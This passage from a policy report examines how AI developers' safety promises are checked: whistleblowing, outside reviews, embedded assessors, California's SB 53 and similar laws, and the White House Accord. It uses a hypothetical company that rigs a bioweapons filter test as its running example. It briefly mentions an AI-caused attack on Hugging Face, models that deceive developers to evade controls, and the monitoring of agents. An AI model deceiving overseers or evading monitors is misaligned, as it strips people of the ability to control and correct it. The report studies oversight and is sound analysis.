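SB 53 probably covers Ines, because testing the filter is part of assessing catastrophic risk. It probably doesn't cover a sales engineer who came across the deleted requests in a shared folder, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected crime or other legal violation to a supervisor or the government. SB 53 does not protect contractors, who do a good deal of model testing, or employees who go to a newspaper.

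### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers exposed another gap. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information in a "significant breach of trust". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the incident.

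Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the dangers of self-policing. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, may well be right about self-policing, but this case is weak evidence because outsiders don't know exactly what the researchers shared or what permission they had. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint about confidential material.

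The researchers also warned that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, which OpenAI disputes in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Some fear seems likely whoever was right, because employees who brief outside evaluators now know that a dispute over what to share can end in dismissal. SB 53 would not clearly help, because outside evaluators are not among the people who can receive a protected report. If Tarn dismissed Ines for sending her results to an outside evaluator, she would have a weaker case than if she had sent them to the attorney general.

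### When must outsiders review a Risk Report?

Outside reviewers might catch Tarn's breach even if no employee reported it. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that this much has been removed.

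These conditions leave large gaps. Tarn's model can help make biological weapons, but Anthropic's rules would not require a review if the model does not speed up AI research enough. GovAI complained that version 3.0 required independent review only in narrow circumstances and left Anthropic "grading its own homework". Anthropic has since partly addressed this complaint by letting the trustees request a review of any Risk Report, though they need some reason to suspect a problem before they ask.

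The first condition also depended on a disputed judgment. On November 6, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the research threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy leaves it to Anthropic to decide whether the threshold has been crossed, so an outsider's opinion cannot trigger a review.

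Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, but the LTBT must approve them, which makes it harder for management to pick lenient ones. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and everyone above them in the organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not be related to, in a romantic relationship with, or living with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

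These rules leave out some ordinary ties, such as close friendships and past relationships. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges concludes that METR is neither independent nor well staffed enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is hard to dispute. METR was later willing to question Anthropic's conclusions, which is evidence that the social ties have not silenced it, though they could still affect which questions it asks.

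Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trustees, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It may withhold only what the law or its legal rights require. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trustees consider a report, but it has not promised this, so a review could still arrive too late to influence a decision.

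At Tarn, a reviewer would see the score of 99.6% but might not see the original 500 requests. A careful reviewer would ask how Tarn chose the 472 requests and whether it had changed the set. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions, but this does not guarantee that a reviewer would see the underlying records.

### What METR's reviews found

METR has published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

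Anthropic behaved well here, but the veto is still a problem because readers would never see a review that a company had blocked. The published reviews may therefore give too favorable an impression. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms.

METR had much better access for the second review, which covered automated research and questioned whether Anthropic's July models were below the research threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the version METR could read. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

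Both versions could be true, because an estimate just under two is less than two. But the public version made the threshold look far off, and only someone who had read the private version could have noticed this. The review appeared on November 5, nearly four months after the date the report covered.

METR has also reviewed several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant provided its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each launch, which suits internal models because their developers may never launch them.

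### How a procedural check can miss bad judgment

Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only whether the company followed its policy's main procedures. The policy does not promise to publish the result.

Tarn would probably pass a review that only checked whether each step was documented, as long as no rule prohibited changing the test. Its staff tested the filter and wrote a report, the chief executive approved it, and the board received a copy. The mistake was to treat 28 dangerous requests as unrealistic, and a reviewer would need to understand biological weapons to see why that was wrong.

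If Tarn's policy required staff to record every change to a test and have a second team approve it, the reviewer could find a missing approval without knowing any biology. The rule would not help if the second team had approved the deletion for the same bad reasons.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Embedded assessors work inside a company and can, in principle, examine its records as well as its finished models. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this kind of access in September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments.

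OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Some of the terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes other terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
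| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Transluce can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

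Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Under the same rule, Ines could not speak privately to an assessor at Tarn unless she was already on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

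OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so. At Tarn, the assessor might have to write that the company declined to confirm information about its filter test, which would alert readers without telling them what happened.

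Transluce controls its own report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because internal use is where outsiders most need help. OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time to fix problems before publishing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a broken promise, since the company could use the time to rewrite the promise.

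Transluce first takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to executives and the SSC. It can also approach the SSC directly. The SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including those about internal models. This may be the most valuable term, because it gives the directors who can halt a release some evidence unedited by management.

**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's embedded team and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. People who will see valuable secrets need some screening, but it also lets OpenAI exclude a difficult investigator. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which avoids one obvious conflict. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like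 contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. OpenAI's pilots include ways to escalate concerns, but at least two of the pilots end within a few months. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so it is too early to say whether access will stay this narrow.

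Even limited outside access can help expose and fix gaps in a company's monitoring. OpenAI let METR stress-test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. In October, METR reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

### Which route would catch Tarn?

| Route | Access | Independence | Publication | Power to compel a response |
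|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report, under Anthropic's rules | High, because staff see the work itself | Low, because the company investigates itself | Optional | None for the employee, but the board can order changes |
| Report to California's attorney general | Depends on the employee's evidence and what the company hands over | High | Possible, through a lawsuit | Can demand documents and sue |
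| Outside review of a Risk Report | The full report, but not all the underlying records | Fairly high, with the LTBT's approval | Public, without confidential details | None |
| Yearly procedural review | Enough to check the main procedures | Uncertain, because the company commissions it | Not promised | None |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Deep, within an agreed scope | Moderate, because OpenAI controls access | Public, after redactions | None, but some can go to the SSC |

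Ines is much more likely than any outsider to expose Tarn's breach, because she knows the 28 requests existed. An assessor would have to ask for earlier versions of the test, and Tarn would have to agree that they were within the assessor's scope. But neither Ines nor the outside reviewers can stop the launch.

With two weeks left, Ines would probably do best to report the deletion in writing to someone outside her manager's chain of command and ask that the directors see both scores. If Tarn went ahead anyway, she could take the same evidence to the attorney general, whose office can demand documents. A company may hand over little of use, as California alleges OpenAI did, but Tarn would find that much harder if Ines has kept the original results.

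## When does the law make a developer follow its own safety policy?

If Ines took Tarn's original test results to California's attorney general, the office would need to show that Tarn had broken a law. Breaking a voluntary policy is not in itself illegal. But if a statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, a developer that violates its framework also violates the statute.

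### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The term means a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The duty covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. The company decides what to promise on each. Tarn could promise a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests, one that blocks 60%, or an "appropriate" one. All three would probably satisfy the duty to describe an approach, but the attorney general could prove a breach of the first two much more easily.

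Only the attorney general can sue, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Another analysis, for the California State Assembly, describes the removal of a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

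When a company releases a new model to outsiders, SB 53 requires it to publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The public cannot see these summaries.

A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI accidents so far, injured nobody, so the law may not have required a report unless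 the attack fell under that exception.

The computing threshold leaves another gap: if a developer learns to train models with less computing, it could build a dangerous one with fewer than 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would not require it to follow any framework for that model. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and annually after that.

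A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tarn could lower its filter standard from 99% to 90%, publish the new rule and its reasons that morning, and launch in the afternoon. It might also try to launch first and publish the change four weeks later, but that would be riskier because a court might hold Tarn to the 99% standard, which was still the published one at launch.

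### A $1 million fine for a $500 million launch

Suppose SB 53 required Tarn to follow its framework, but Tarn launched with the 94% filter and published the false score of 99.6%. It would have broken its framework and probably also made a false statement about its compliance, which SB 53 prohibits unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a court counted two violations, the maximum fine would be $2 million.

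In the earlier inequality, a company keeps its promise only if its gain, G, is less than both the average punishment, pL, and the cost of amending the policy, A. For Tarn, G is $500 million. Even if the attorney general were certain to catch and fine Tarn, pL would be $2 million, or 0.4% of the gain. The fine alone would deter Tarn only if a court counted more than 500 violations. SB 53 does not say how to count them, so a court might treat each day or each misleading statement as a separate violation, but reaching 500 would be difficult.

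The fine is therefore far too small to deter a profitable launch by itself. SB 53 could still deter one by making punishment more likely, because L also includes the customers, staff and investors a company may lose once a breach becomes public. If the law's protection for whistleblowers and the attorney general's power to investigate raised the chance of punishment from 20% to 30%, the average cost of a breach would rise from $400 million to $600 million, given the total loss of $2 billion assumed earlier. That would be enough to make Tarn keep its promise if amending the policy were expensive, even though the fine would have contributed almost nothing.

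The law also limits what Tarn's directors can do. Because directors may not knowingly break the law, a director who knows that a launch violates the framework can no longer treat the fine as a business expense.

But SB 53 does little to deter a company from weakening its framework. The company must publish a justification, which may embarrass it, but the law imposes no other penalty for the change. Tarn would therefore be safer amending its promise than breaking it, and the law's main effect on a company in Tarn's position may be to make it amend the promise openly.

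### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought the two laws closer together. The final law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature's original bill allowed. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

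The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, regardless of their own policies. A separate Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and a company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025 but still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

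| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Largely the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks, through a framework if the company has signed the Code |
| Enforcer | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
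| Changing the framework | Publish the change and the reasons within 30 days | Largely the same | Under the Code, record the reasons and give the AI Office the new version within five business days |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The maximum European fine rises with a company's worldwide sales. If Tarn had annual worldwide sales of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is more than the $500 million it would gain from launching early. Tarn would still go ahead if it thought the chance of receiving the full fine was below about 83%. With sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, and a one-in-three chance would be enough to deter it. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real deterrent is weaker than in these examples.

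European law also makes it harder for a developer to avoid enforcement by amending its policy. If Tarn lowered its filter standard to 90%, it would no longer be breaking its own rule, but the Commission could find that the new rule failed to reduce the risk enough. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. In California, the attorney general would have to show that Tarn had violated its own policy or lied about it. The Commission's job is harder in one way, because it must judge whether a safeguard is adequate, and the company usually knows more about that than the regulator does.

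### Will federal law replace the state laws?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The second exception could matter for companies that supply models to the military, but only if the contract directly contradicts the law.

The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also turned to Congress. The administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence dates from March 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulators, according to a summary in AGORA's *White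 House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it by July.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its first title covers the governance of frontier AI. The same week, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on what state safety laws have in common. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this approach "reverse federalism", because Congress would adopt rules that states such as California and New York had written first. In early October, The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) still described the federal rules as drafts, and neither proposal appears to have become law since.

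The effect of replacing SB 53 with a federal law would depend mainly on what the new law required. If Congress copied the duty to follow a published framework and attached larger fines, developers would have stronger reasons to keep their promises, and one set of rules would be easier to follow than several. If the law only overrode state laws, companies could go back to treating their frameworks as voluntary in the United States.

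### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came on February 5, 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called it the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but it was taking precautions such as automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

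OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against a model's own misbehavior, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, once the model reaches the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. The group also said SB 53 had made the promises in the framework legally binding.

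OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity skills with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model.

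Two parts of this defense are weak. OpenAI could have changed the rule's wording earlier, but it clarified the rule when doing so allowed a launch. It also admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous at all. Still, OpenAI ran its review process, and a company can honestly disagree with its critics about what a sentence means.

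Under SB 53, a company that makes a false statement about its compliance can defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The text contains no such defense for a company that fails to follow its framework. A company's interpretation of a purely voluntary policy is usually final, but if the attorney general sued under SB 53, a judge would have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's interpretation would be only one side's argument.

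The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the breach as something "some have claimed". California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but that case centers on the Hugging Face attack. The allegation shows that SB 53 gives critics a legal argument against a release, but there is no public sign that the allegation has had any consequence for OpenAI beyond bad publicity.

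Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it whenever it likes, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it.

### OpenAI's second safety document

OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as the document that SB 53 requires. It also summarizes how OpenAI meets the European Code of Practice. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework "watered-down". The two frameworks compare as follows on three subjects.

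| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capabilities | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt to development, but no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with outside testers if it thinks a release warrants this and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
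| Internal use | Covers significant agents that only staff use | Covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight |

The difference is greatest for critical capabilities. The newer document sorts models into three tiers, and its top tier for cybersecurity describes nearly the same abilities as the Critical level, such as attacking many well-protected systems through unknown flaws without human help. But it doesn't say that OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches this tier, only that the model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This perhaps implies that OpenAI would stop otherwise. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August, it was following the older document. If it had carried on, California would have had trouble proving a breach of the newer one.

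Not For Private Gain's criticism about outside testing is correct but somewhat overstated. The older promise already lets OpenAI decide whether a release needs outside testers, so the company could avoid them under either document if it wanted to. But the newer wording removes the presumption that OpenAI will use them.

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's newer document applies to internal models only for that one risk, and only sometimes. It does not clearly cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to design a biological weapon, for example. The attorney general could argue that this is narrower than the law requires, but a description with little detail may satisfy a law that asks a company to describe its approach.

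The newer framework also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, political manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the older document's three main areas. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory". For models covered by European law, OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether its published risk report on its most capable models needs updating.

OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the newer document. The company presents material changes to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly give either body the right to reject them.

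SB 53 may have encouraged OpenAI to write a second, weaker document. The law fines developers for breaking their promises but not for keeping them vague, so a cautious lawyer will want the binding document to make as few precise promises as possible. Other companies have the same incentive. According to TensorFeed, a technology news site, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If so, SB 53's rule on amendments would not have applied when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the voluntary policy two months later.

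It is harder to show that the law made either company less careful. OpenAI kept the stricter document and acted on it in August. Before 2026, no state law required it to follow any framework, so even a weak enforceable document adds a legal constraint. A company might also have two documents for an innocent reason, since legal definitions of risks and covered models may not suit its engineers. But if the Midas Project was right that SB 53 covered the Preparedness Framework in February, OpenAI's critics lost a legal argument in May, and anyone making the same complaint about a later model would have to find a matching promise in the newer document.

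SB 53 may still give the older document some legal force. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and this rule is not limited to the designated framework. If OpenAI publicly claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework when it had not, the attorney general might be able to sue. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it had reasonably believed the claim was true. Lawmakers could close more of the gap by setting minimum contents for the enforceable framework, such as a numerical standard for safeguards, or by requiring companies to follow every safety policy they publish. Companies might respond to the second requirement by publishing less.

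### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, and stop it from breaking into other systems
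2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix any problems
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people

This is close to the three lines of defense that banks use, with an outside auditor added. It also lets auditors report to the directors, which would help when managers filter bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees that could take on the fourth role.

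The accord originally gave no dates. On December 3, officials met the companies and announced deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will introduce the controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

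A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, before the auditor has examined anything. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are internal, so an auditor may check a company against a standard the company wrote. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

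The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", states no consequences for a company that ignores it. A court can, however, enforce the agreement that California's attorney general reached with OpenAI over its restructuring, although that is not a statute either. The accord also covers only the companies that chose to sign, which Microsoft did not, while SB 53 covers any developer that meets its thresholds. A company also cannot withdraw from a statute when a rival catches up, which is probably when it would most want to withdraw.

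Yet the accord goes further than SB 53 in one important respect, because the six companies have voluntarily promised to hire auditors, while California's lawmakers dropped independent audits from their bill. The companies may have been more willing to make this promise because there is no penalty for breaking it. They also had reason to please the president, whose administration can buy their products and write rules that affect them. A company that openly ignored the accord might lose the administration's favor, but an administration that wants the industry to move fast may not punish a company for a safety failure.

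The signatories disagree about what should come next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. SB 53 might give some of the accord's standards legal force without a new law, because it requires a company's framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the six companies agreed on a standard for controls and wrote it into their California frameworks, the attorney general could then enforce it.

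### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, a group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

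The nonprofits could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, because only the attorney general can. SB 53 would also have been of little use to them, since it lets a developer build any model that its own framework permits. California's unfair-competition law allows a court to order a company to stop a harmful practice, whether or not the company promised to avoid it.

The nonprofits face serious obstacles. A private plaintiff under that law must normally have lost money or property because of the practice, and fear of a future catastrophe may not count as such a loss. The judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced to develop, without a statute that sets the limit. The executives' warnings are awkward for the companies, but a warning that a technology could be dangerous does not prove that developing it is an unfair business practice.

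If the nonprofits won, the order would require five leading developers to stop together, so none could overtake the others. This would avoid one objection to a voluntary pause, but the order would not bind developers outside the case, including those in China.

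## How does a company's authority differ from a state's?

A company creates its own safety body, pays for it and can usually dissolve it, and that body has no power over other companies' models. A state can bind every developer in its territory, whether or not they agree, and punish those that disobey. A court could, for example, order five developers to stop at the same time. People can challenge a state's decisions in court and vote out the politicians responsible. But a state can also push a developer to be less careful than the developer wants to be. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two restrictions on its models, and one court found that the Pentagon retaliated when the company's leaders objected in public.

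### One refusal by a committee, another by an agency

Suppose Tarn gives the decision about its biological-weapons filter to a safety committee of three directors, which refuses to release the model. Suppose also that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses to approve a company's new heart drug because the trials do not show that it works.

Federal law bans the sale of a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the company has to supply the evidence. If the agency's reviewers find problems, they list them in a letter to the company. The company can run another trial and reapply, take the dispute to more senior officials, or ask for a formal hearing. If the agency still refuses, the company can go to a federal appeals court. The judges check whether the agency followed the law and had enough evidence, but generally leave the science to the agency's experts.

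Tarn's chief executive needs none of this. The board set up the committee, so it can overrule the committee the same afternoon.

| | Tarn's safety committee | The FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can appeal a refusal | Executives, to the board | The applicant, within the agency and then in court |
| Who can overrule it | The board | The health secretary, a court, or Congress by changing the law |
| Who can cut its funding | The board or the chief executive | Congress |
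| Who can replace its leaders | The board | The president, with the Senate's consent to a new commissioner |
| Whom its rules bind | Tarn | Everyone who sells drugs in the United States |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the strongest safety bodies at any developer, gets some of its strength from a state. It is harder to push aside than Tarn's largely because OpenAI promised California's attorney general to preserve the committee's powers.

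The last row of the table matters most for competition. If Tarn's committee holds back the model, a rival can sell a similar one the next day. A drug company that does not get approval does not lose its American customers to a competitor that skipped the trials, because the competitor needs approval too. Requiring approval from every company largely removes the argument that a careful company only loses customers to careless ones.

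Politicians can interfere with the FDA, but they usually have to do it publicly. In 2011 the agency concluded that girls under 17 could safely buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, publicly overruled it. Campaigners for wider access were already suing over the agency's restrictions, and in 2013 a federal judge found Sebelius's decision politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the limits. If Tarn's board overruled its committee, outsiders might never hear of it, and they would probably have no right to sue.

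### What thalidomide changed

In September 1960, when the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States, the FDA did not yet have an approval power. A company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company complained to her superiors but could not dismiss her. By the time it withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe.

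Congress then required the agency's approval before any new drug went on sale, so a drug would stay off the market if the agency did nothing. Before that, the agency had in effect a veto, which had worked only because one official was stubborn enough to keep using it.

The old law also had a gap around testing. While Kelsey was holding up the application, Richardson-Merrell gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for testing, and some of their patients had children with birth defects. A rule about sales came too late to protect these patients. Similarly, a rule about public launches comes too late for a model that a developer's staff are already using. Congress also tightened the rules on testing when it changed the law.

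Drug approval has serious drawbacks. The agency aims to decide on an ordinary application about ten months after accepting it, and the trials before that take years. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug are much harder to identify than patients injured by a bad one, so an agency may well be too cautious.

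A state regulator can also be too friendly to the industry it oversees. Drug companies' fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. A company pays its application fee whatever the agency decides, which limits the conflict of interest but does not remove it. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although 10 of its 11 outside advisers had voted against treating the main trial as good evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. Three advisers resigned, and congressional investigators later criticized the agency for working unusually closely with the manufacturer.

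Copying this system for AI would be difficult. A developer may release several models in the ten months the FDA takes to review one drug. Drug reviewers also have an accepted way to test whether a drug works, the controlled trial, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model is safe.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can try to imitate a court instead. Meta has probably gone furthest in this direction with its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, then called Facebook, published the board's charter in 2019, and the board issued its first rulings in January 2021.

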